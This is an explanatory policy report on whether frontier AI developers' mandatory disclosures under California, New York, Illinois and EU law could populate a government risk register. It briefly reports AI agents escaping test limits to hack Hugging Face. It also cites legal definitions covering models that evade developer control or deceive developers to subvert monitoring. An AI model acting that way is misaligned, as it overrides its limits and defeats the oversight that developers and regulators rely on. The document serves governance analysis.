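# Whether mandatory developer disclosures could supply a government frontier AI risk register

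## What would a government risk register for frontier AI have to contain?

A risk register is a regularly updated list of hazards, with a judgement of how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. Governments use such lists to decide what to prepare for. A register for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models, would also record the evidence on each hazard, the safeguards already in place, and how confident officials are in their judgement. The companies that build the models hold much of that evidence. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now have laws that require those companies to report to public authorities. It is an open question whether such reports could supply a register, or whether a government would also need knowledge of its own.

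### How the UK National Risk Register works

The United Kingdom's National Risk Register is a useful template because the government publishes the method along with the results. The register is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. The current edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July 2026. It contains 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). They range from flooding and power cuts to an attack on a NATO ally.

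The previous edition of the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) explains in detail how officials build an entry. A department or other government body owns each risk and is responsible for its scores. The owner works from a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the event, excluding very unlikely variations. Cabinet Office guidance to risk owners, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), explains that without a common rule, the government could end up comparing the best case for some risks with the worst case for others. The guidance also tells owners to base the scenario on suitable background information, such as intelligence reports, accurate datasets or historical precedent.

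Assessors then estimate likelihood, the chance that the scenario happens at least once in a set period. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for malicious acts, because malicious threats change faster. For accidents and natural hazards, assessors base the estimate on data, modelling and expert analysis. For attacks, they combine the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets into one percentage. A chance below 0.2% scores 1, 0.2% to 1% scores 2, 1% to 5% scores 3, 5% to 25% scores 4, and anything over 25% scores 5. Each boundary is five times the one below, so an estimate can be off by a factor of two and still get the same score.

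Assessors also score impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). They consider seven kinds of harm, including harm to human welfare, essential services, the economy and the environment, and base the score on the most severe consequences. Panels of experts from industry, universities, charities and local bodies then challenge the assessment.

The pandemic entry describes a scenario in which an unknown pathogen makes up to half the population ill. Officials rate its impact as catastrophic and its likelihood as 5–25%. They also change scores when they learn more about a risk, even if nothing has happened. For the 2026 edition, they raised the impact score for a water supply failure to 5 because further analysis had shown much larger effects on essential services than they had expected.

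### Where AI stands in the UK's assessments

Frontier AI has no entry of its own in the National Risk Register. The seven new risks in 2026 are a cyber attack on water infrastructure, a failure of digital resilience, a cyber attack on data infrastructure, other disruption to data infrastructure, interference in democracy, disruption of the criminal justice system, and accidental damage to the gas transmission network. The UK government's guide describes AI as something that makes other risks worse, for instance by automating cyber attacks and making them easier to launch.

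The UK government classes AI itself as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that erodes the economy, security or way of life, rather than an acute risk, which is a discrete event that calls for an emergency response. It covers 26 chronic risks in a separate document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, first published in July 2025. The AI entry concentrates on frontier models. It describes current evidence, vulnerabilities, mitigations and possible futures, and maps links to other risks, including the use of frontier AI to design bioweapons. It names no particular model. It also gives no score for likelihood or impact, because the government considers probabilistic methods less effective for systemic, enduring risks.

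The government's science department keeps a third list, an AI risk register that includes loss of control. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, mentioned it in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A member of Parliament had asked in February 2026 whether the next National Risk Register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, and Jarvis also pointed to the chronic classification. Ministers had earlier promised to consult in 2024 on a similar register for the whole economy, according to a law firm's summary, Haynes Boone's *Publication of UK Government's Response to 2023 White Paper on AI Regulation*. Jarvis did not describe the department's method, so it is unclear whether the register's entries carry scores or where their evidence comes from.

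The chronic label fits job losses or a slow loss of trust in news, but it fits less well when an AI model causes harm in a single incident. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents (AI models that carry out tasks in many steps) got around the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. Such a break-in is discrete and time-bound, which is how the government defines an acute risk. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, described the episode in a September letter to the minister for AI, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), and asked what reporting requirements cover such incidents and whether they are adequate.

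The UK already plans for consequences whatever their cause, and emergency services could respond to a data centre knocked out by an AI model in largely the same way as to one knocked out by a flood. But anyone trying to prevent the event has to know which models could cause it and what prevents them from doing so. The UK's method also allows for a specialist list. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) applies similar scenarios and 1-to-5 scores to health hazards alone.

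### What developers know, and how a government can find out

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes foundation models as general-purpose technologies that take large amounts of data and computing power to produce and can power many applications. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models. GO-Science, the UK government's science office, uses a similar definition, and laws usually identify frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them.

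Developers know things about their models that governments do not. They choose the training data, test a model before anyone outside has seen it, often use it inside the company, and can see how customers use it after release. Bommasani and colleagues relied heavily on the companies' own documents to show that dangerous capabilities had grown during 2025. In one of these documents, Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an early warning threshold for cyber attacks, and that a revision in the next few months might reach the critical level, at which a model cuts the cost of a high-impact attack about tenfold. Officials without access to the model would have had trouble working that out. But companies chose to publish little about risk. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard of major developers, gave them an average of 31% for openness about how they reduce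 risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects in the world.

A government can close the gap in several ways, which differ in who decides what the government sees. The first group relies on reporting duties, which legally require a company to tell an authority or the public something without being asked. The company may have to make a public disclosure, which anyone can read and criticise; a confidential filing, which can include details that would be unsafe or commercially damaging to publish; or an incident report, which is due only after a particular kind of event. In each case the legislature fixes the topics in advance and the company writes the account.

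An information request is a regulator's formal demand that a company hand over particular information. Officials choose the question and can follow up if the answer does not satisfy them. But they have to know enough to ask, and the company still supplies the answer.

Independent testing is evaluation by a government body or by an outside party that does not answer to the developer. It produces evidence that the developer did not write, though testers usually need the developer's cooperation to get access to a model before release. Officials can also inspect a company's records and security on site. The UK's testing body is the AI Security Institute. When a member of Parliament asked whether current risk modelling for frontier AI was adequate, the March 2026 written answer from Kanishka Narayan, then a junior science minister, mostly described the institute's work with companies and the national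 security community.

The methods work best together. Bommasani and colleagues recommend "trust but verify", in which companies contribute their expertise and others check their claims. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, puts access first. Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies* summarises its argument that government should secure information about threats from frontier AI so that it can assess the risk at all.

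### A blank entry

The table shows one entry for a hazard similar to the July break-in. "Without human direction" means no person told the model to break in, even if someone had given it the task it was working on.

| Field | What belongs in it | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The event, with its reasonable worst-case scenario | A frontier model breaks into outside computer networks without human direction |
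| Models concerned | Models able to do this, released or in internal use, and the tools they have | |
| Capability evidence | Results of tests of relevant skills, with the conditions of each test | |
| Safeguards | Measures that prevent, detect or stop a break-in, and evidence that they work | |
| Incidents so far | Known events and near misses, with causes | |
| Likelihood | Chance of the scenario within a stated period, scored 1 to 5 | |
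| Impact | Harm if the scenario happens, scored 1 to 5 | |
| Confidence | Strength of the evidence behind the two scores | |
| Date | When officials last reviewed the entry | |

The register's field for models has to record the tools and interfaces around each model as well as its name. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) treats this whole system as the proper object of assessment. A model that can only answer questions poses a different hazard from the same model with a command line and an internet connection.

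Likelihood is the hardest field to fill. The UK method has one procedure for accidents and another for attacks, and this hazard fits neither well. It has no long record of past events from which to calculate a frequency, as storms do, and no human attacker whose intent an intelligence agency could assess. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that many harms from frontier AI have neither happened nor occurred to anyone, and that probabilities lose much of their meaning when analysts cannot list the possible events. The House of Lords Library also calls the likelihood and impact of losing control of AI uncertain.

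These are good reasons to be cautious about the number, but not to leave the field empty. The argument in *Dark Speculation* applies most strongly to a register that claims to be complete, and less to a single entry about one event that people can describe and that has now, in some form, happened. The UK also scores the risk of a pandemic from a pathogen nobody has identified, although it can draw on earlier pandemics to do so.

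Australian researchers adapted the UK method to AI and asked 64 experts in AI and governance about five threats, according to The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025). The experts estimated a 10–20% chance that a loss of control would cause at least moderate harm in Australia within five years, meaning more than nine deaths or over $20 million in costs. That would score 4 on the UK scale, the same as a pandemic. The experts estimated a 40–50% chance of such harm from AI giving more people access to dangerous capabilities, such as the means to build a bioweapon.

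Expert judgement can therefore produce scores without developers' reports, but it cannot fill the rows above the scores. The Australian figures concern broad threats and do not cover specific models, their test results or their safeguards, so an official would have nothing to update when a new model came out. Because these scores rest on judgement, the entry also needs a field for confidence. A 10–20% estimate from a panel gets the same score as one based on a century of river levels, and a minister deciding where to spend money should know how each estimate was made.

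### Five tests for a source of entries

Information has to pass the same tests before it can support a register entry, whether it comes from a company's filing, a regulator's demand or a government laboratory.

Coverage is the extent to which the source includes the developers, models and events that matter. Some gaps are acceptable in the National Risk Register because it is meant to present a representative set of risks, not a complete list. Gaps matter more in an entry about models that break into networks. If the reporting rules don't cover one capable developer, the entry will contain no evidence about its models, and officials may mistake that for a sign that the risk is low.

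A source can cover every developer and still fail on content, meaning that its reports lack the information the register's fields require. For example, a company may describe its safety committees and review procedures at length without giving any test results. The description may be true and useful for other purposes, but nobody can use it to estimate the likelihood of a risk.

Timely information matters more for frontier AI than for most hazards. In 2025, the UK government estimated that the computing power used to train AI models was doubling every three to four months. Bommasani and colleagues found that the evidence on weapons risks and loss of control had grown between their draft in March of that year and their final report in June. Information that reaches officials a year late may describe models that nobody uses any more. The UK now updates its classified assessment continuously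 instead of in fixed editions, so officials could revise a frontier AI entry at any time if they received new evidence.

Accuracy means that the information is true and that someone other than its author can check it. Companies have commercial reasons to present their products as safe, and even an honest company can run a faulty test. Errors in the information carry through to the scores, where they are harder to spot because a 3 looks the same whether the test behind it was sound or faulty.

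The last test is whether officials can compare reports from different developers. The UK insists on common scales and worst-case scenarios for this reason, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) counts a comparable way of identifying risks among the foundations of governing them. Shared vocabulary is already available. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists several catalogues of AI risks, including the AI Risk Repository, although the workshop paper *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that many of that catalogue's entries overlap. Shared methods are much scarcer. The workshop paper also observes that the EU AI Act and California's law call for risk assessments but largely leave open how to do them, so regulators receive qualitative descriptions and competing approaches. If one company reports how many simulated networks its model broke into, and another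 reports that it considers the risk low, an official cannot rank the two models, even if both companies are telling the truth.

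## What must developers report without being asked?

Four laws impose reporting duties on frontier developers. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and California's law took effect in January 2026. Laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. These two laws borrow most of their wording from California's, so California's definitions matter in those states too.

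### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is usually known by its bill number, SB 53. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, and convened the working group that produced the California report by Bommasani and colleagues. SB 53 follows that report's recommendations. Days before the bill became law, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called its approach "very light-touch" in a legislative analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

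The law applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to train one. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training, including any later rounds, took more than 10^26 computing operations. All the reporting duties apply to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers have only two of these duties: publishing a basic report on each new model and reporting critical safety incidents.

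Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which has a narrow meaning here. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an online collection of AI laws, defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must also do one of the following:

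- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or do something else without oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes harm from information that is already public in much the same form, harm from lawful federal government activity, and harm involving a model and other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as damage.

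The hazard in the blank register entry is a frontier model breaking into outside networks without human direction. Only the worst such break-ins belong in the second category. SB 53 does not require a developer to assess the risk of a break-in that would cost its victims $200 million, though officials would still want that risk in the register.

#### The framework and the transparency report

A large frontier developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe which standards the company follows, what thresholds it uses to decide that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, how it reviews these before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company, and how it uses outside assessors. It must also describe how the company keeps the framework up to date, protects unreleased model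 weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) from theft, responds to critical safety incidents, makes sure staff follow the framework, and manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

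SB 53 lets each company set its own thresholds. The Assembly committee noted that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage the risks. A good argument for this approach is that a capability threshold written into the law in 2025 would probably be out of date by now. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report on the three state laws from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. But officials cannot easily compare thresholds in a register when each company sets its own.

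The transparency report is due when a developer releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Smaller developers must give their website, a way to contact them, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and any other steps they took to follow the framework. They can put all this in a system card or model card, the technical document companies usually publish with a new model.

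The summary of results would be the most useful part of the report for the register's capability evidence field, but the statute sets no minimum level of detail for the summary. A developer could arguably comply with a paragraph saying that it tested the model for dangerous cyber skills and found it below the company's threshold.

Developers publish both documents on their own websites instead of sending them to the state, so officials see the same version as everyone else. They may redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. SB 53 does not require them to send that text to anyone.

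#### Risks from internal use

Large frontier developers must make one regular filing to the government. Every three months, they must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public.

For a register, this may be the most valuable filing in SB 53, because it can cover models that nobody outside the company has seen. But its usefulness depends on the developer. The company can choose a different schedule if it is reasonable and the company tells the office in writing. What the office learns also depends largely on what the company chooses to assess, because the duty is to summarise "any assessment". The company must follow its framework, which has to describe how it assesses these risks, but it writes that framework itself.

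#### Critical safety incidents

Under SB 53, a critical safety incident is any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to bring out this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

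The items on stolen weights, materialised risks and loss of control all require actual harm. If the weights of the world's most capable model were stolen, the developer would not have to report the theft unless someone was hurt as a result. The Assembly committee's analysis shows that legislators chose this limit. Its list of late changes to the bill includes narrowing some categories to incidents that actually result in harm. Property damage counts only if it exceeds $1 billion and meets the other conditions for a catastrophic risk.

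Only the item on deception can include a near miss, and only if all its conditions are met. It does not cover a model that deceives a customer rather than the developer, or one that breaks out of its restrictions without deceiving the developer. Even when the deception is clear, the behaviour must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does.

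A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state's reporting form has to cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain statement of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. The statute does not list the model's name, the cause, the failed safeguards or any changes the developer has made since. A careful developer would probably include some of this in its statement. The developer may amend its report if it learns more, but it does not have to, so the official record could contain only what it understood in the first 15 days.

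The office may also designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting rules are equivalent to or stricter than California's. A developer can then satisfy California's rules by declaring that it will follow the federal ones. The federal rules need not require any report to California, so the state could stop receiving incident reports from developers that choose this option.

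#### Penalties

Under SB 53, the Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer that fails to publish or send a required document, report an incident, or follow its own framework, or that makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework. A false statement is not a violation if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company above the $500 million threshold. The penalty section applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that concealed an incident would break the law but face no fine under SB 53.

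Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. According to the Assembly committee, they set a maximum penalty of $10 million and a revenue threshold of $100 million, and required independent audits from 2030.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. In a memorandum quoted in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed the amendments, which repealed the original text and replaced it with a considerably different one. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives the new text in full.

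The act originally determined which developers it covered by the cost of the computing power that went into a model, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), but the amendments replaced this test with California's $500 million revenue test. They also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The maximums are now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The amendments moved the start date from 90 days after the act became law to 1 January 2027. Earlier drafts included third-party audits and protection for whistleblowers, but the final act has neither, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

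The remaining provisions are close to SB 53. Both laws define a frontier model, catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident the same way, and they require the same contents in the transparency report and the incident form. The framework must cover the same ten matters, although New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each one. Both laws also require quarterly summaries of internal-use assessments, but under New York's law developers need the state's agreement to use a different schedule.

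New York's deadline for incident reports is much shorter, at 72 hours. The period starts when a frontier developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. Because of the second condition, a company cannot wait for an internal investigation to conclude before reporting. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as in California. New York also allows developers to follow a designated federal standard instead, but they must send the state a copy of each report when they send it to federal authorities.

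The reports go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the department has been a leading regulator of cybersecurity for almost a decade, so it has experience supervising companies that are reluctant to discuss their weaknesses. Large frontier developers pay for the office in proportional shares. Each must also file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, and renew it every two years or when the information changes. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and three contacts. This gives officials a list of companies and whom to contact at each, but no information about models or risks. A company that fails to file, or fails to correct false information, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

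The New York office's power to make rules could matter more to a register than any of these filings. The office can make rules to implement the act, and it may also consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The act's examples include information after a critical safety incident and the delivery of frontier AI frameworks to the office. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable general power. New York could therefore correct some of SB 53's omissions without new legislation, for example by requiring a follow-up report on the cause of each incident. It could perhaps also require developers to present their test results in a common format. It is less clear that a power over reporting and publication would let New York tell companies which tests to run.

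New York's Attorney General can seek as much as $1 million the first time a company breaks the law, and three times that for any further violation. These penalties cover much the same failures as California's and, like California's, apply only to large frontier developers.

### Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Public Act 104-0538, originally Senate Bill 315) on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, Capitol News Illinois, 2026). The Illinois House passed it by 110 votes to none (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo an audit start a year later.

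The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same thresholds and definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident as the California and New York laws. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. The reports go to the Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The agency also receives the quarterly summaries on internal use. Large developers must file a disclosure statement like New York's, but renew it every year. The maximum penalties also match New York's, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

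Illinois also requires large developers to provide the risk summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, so that others can verify their claims more easily. Officials could load these summaries into a database without retyping them, which could help with comparison. But results from companies that ran different tests would still not be comparable.

The larger addition is an annual audit by an independent third party. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes this as the first such requirement in the United States. The duty applies to a company from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The company must hire an auditor that has experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial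 interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the company may require it to read them on site and take no copies.

The auditor reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the section of the act that covers frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. The auditor must also describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The same section prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor might reasonably check some of the company's claims against its records. But the auditor does not have to test a model or judge how dangerous it is, and a company could pass by fully following a weak framework. The audit also does not cover the separate section on incident reports.

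Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the Attorney General. Even if officials ask for access to the report, the company can redact it. Suitable auditors may also be scarce at first. Latham & Watkins expects that traditional auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the act requires.

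### The EU AI Act

The EU's rules cover more models than the state laws and apply earlier in a model's life. *Article 51, EU AI Act* presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The act classifies such a model as having systemic risk, its term for large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission can change the threshold as technology develops.

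Article 52 then requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of it becoming known that the model will. The law firm Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act* reproduces the text and its recitals, which explain that developers can know this before training ends because they allocate computing power well before a large training run. A developer may argue in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can reject the argument if the evidence is too weak. The Commission can also designate a model itself, including one whose developer failed to notify it. It must publish a list of all models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

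Of anything in the four laws, that list comes closest to the register's field for models concerned. The notification itself contains little information about what a model can do, since its purpose is to establish that the model has crossed the threshold. Under SB 53, the first public report on a model may not come until the day of release, and no state office has to compile the reports.

Article 53 requires developers to keep technical documentation, but this is not really a reporting duty, because the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives the documentation only when it asks. The EU's Code of Practice provides a standard form for the documentation. The form covers the model's architecture and size, its training method and data, the computing power and energy used, its intended uses, and the software and hardware it works with (artificialintelligenceact.eu,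 *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Developers that have signed the Code complete the form before putting a model on the EU market and keep the form for at least ten years. Free and open-source models are exempt from this documentation unless they pose systemic risk.

Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack, and report serious incidents. Developers must send incident reports to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities "without undue delay" (Prighter's copy of the articles, *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*). The reports must include possible corrective measures, which the American incident forms do not mention.

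The EU also defines a reportable event more broadly. Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or serious harm to a person's health. The act's definition also includes serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. It sets no minimum number of deaths or monetary threshold, but it does require harm, so a break-in that a developer stopped in time would not usually qualify.

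### The EU's Code of Practice

The act gives little detail on how developers should carry out the Article 55 duties. Most of the detail is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI. The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. Signing the Code is voluntary. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will assume that a company following the Code complies with the act. A company that does not sign must still meet Article 55 but can demonstrate this in another way, so its reports may look quite different.

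A signatory must finalise its Safety and Security Framework, the EU counterpart of the frontier AI framework, within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It must give the AI Office the complete, unredacted text within five business days of finalising it. Before release, it must also send the AI Office a Model Report. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), this report describes the model's characteristics and how the company assessed and reduced the systemic risks. The report also documents external evaluations, and the company must update it as the risks change. The AI Office therefore receives, in confidence and before release, much of the information that California's officials have to find on a company's website.

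The Code also comes closest to supplying the register's hardest fields. Signatories must write detailed scenarios for each systemic risk and estimate the likelihood and severity of the harm. They must set measurable risk tiers, including at least one that no model has reached, and forecast when their models will pass the highest tier reached so far. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin for weaknesses in the tests, such as a failure to draw out a model's full abilities.

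One of the four regimes calls for a likelihood estimate. But the estimate may be a number, a score or a description in words, and each company chooses its own scenarios and method. Each estimate would also cover only the company's own model. To fill the register, officials would need the chance that any frontier model causes the event. They could not get this by adding up the companies' estimates, because those rest on different assumptions and may count some of the same dangers twice.

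The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, from two to 15 days depending on severity, with the shortest for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists what the report must contain: a timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's role, the corrective actions and a root cause analysis. The company must then update the report every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and file a final version within 60 days after that. It must also look for incidents in news reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other developers a way to report them. An American filing could contain little beyond the fact that something happened, but a complete EU report should contain enough to revise the register's fields for safeguards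 and incidents.

### Setting the duties against a register entry

The table shows how the duties apply to the fields of the register entry, assuming that every law is in force and that the developer is large enough to be subject to all of them and has signed the EU Code. The state laws share a column because their filings have nearly the same content.

Three of the gaps in the last column are especially serious. No law requires developers to report likelihood on a common scale for a stated period, and none sets a common measure of capability. None requires a rating of how strong the evidence is, although the EU Code makes companies allow for uncertainty in their own decisions. The state laws also don't require any office to score the hazards. New York's and Illinois's annual reports, which start in 2028 and 2029, may include any information that officials consider relevant to frontier model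 safety, so either state could publish something like a register entry if it had the evidence.

| Register field | California, New York and Illinois | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | What no law supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Statutory categories of catastrophic risk; framework | Developer's own risk scenarios | One worst-case scenario that all developers use |
| Models concerned | Transparency report at release; quarterly summary on internal use | Two-week notification; Commission's public list; Model Report | A current record of the tools each model can use |
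| Capability evidence | Summary of assessment results in the transparency report | Model Report | A common measure of capability |
| Safeguards | Framework; transparency report; Illinois audit of compliance | Unredacted framework; Model Report | A common test of whether safeguards work |
| Incidents so far | Critical safety incident report within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York and Illinois) | Serious incident report within 2 to 15 days, with updates and a final report | Reports of most near misses |
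| Likelihood | Nothing | Developer's own estimate, in numbers or words | A probability for a stated period, on a common scale |
| Impact | A single cutoff: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Developer's own estimate of severity | A score on a common scale |
| Confidence | Nothing | Safety margins that allow for uncertainty | A rating of the strength of the evidence |
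| Date | Dates of releases and incidents; annual framework review | Dates of notifications, reports and updates | The date of the government's own review |

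## What can a regulator demand when a filing says too little?

A transparency report may contain little more than a statement that a model fell below its developer's own threshold. An official filling in the register would want to know which tests the company ran, how the model scored, and what tools the model had during testing. A reporting duty gives the official no way to find out. An information request lets the regulator write the question, set a deadline, and penalise a company that doesn't answer or answers falsely.

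The European Commission now has a broad power to demand information from frontier developers. The UK has a well-developed version for online platforms, and the United States briefly had a federal one for AI.

### The EU's powers since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, and before then it depended largely on companies' goodwill. Bertuzzi's *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (2026) reports that in March 2026 an official said larger companies had been hesitant to share information, including the training data summary that the act already required. The Next Web reported that the EU also sought access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, for months before the company agreed in June.

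Article 91 of the act now lets the Commission demand the documentation that developers must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and any additional information it needs to assess whether a developer complies with the act. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The developer or its representative must supply the information, as Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)* sets out.

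The act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can also ask the Commission to request information. The panel must need the information for its own work, which includes warning of systemic risks. This route may suit a risk register better than the ordinary one, because the panel is concerned with hazards and not only with whether a company has broken a rule.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model to check compliance when the company's information was insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The panel can prompt an investigation by issuing a formal alert, which requires a simple majority of its members. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers.

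Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and can ask to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It can demand every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It may also require the developer to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, so that the company cannot learn which tests officials chose and prepare a later model for them. Outside experts may run the evaluation, but the Commission must consider whether they share owners, managers or resources with a developer, or have had a contract with one in the previous 12 months.

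Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the developer breaks the act's substantive rules, fails to answer a request or answers it badly, refuses access to a model, or ignores an order to make changes. A company with a safe model could therefore still be fined for a misleading answer. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that such conduct is "finable on its own".

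The procedure is deliberately slow. Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the company preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It has five years from the conduct to impose the fine. Each new request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court. In an urgent case involving a risk of serious damage, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings.

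The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and explains that the AI Office may use its formal powers if those dialogues are not sufficient. This order is sensible when the regulator does not yet know what records a company keeps, because officials can learn from a dialogue that a particular test exists and then ask for its results by name. But a vague or mistaken remark in a meeting probably does not expose the company to a fine in the way that a written answer under Article 91 does.

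### The first requests

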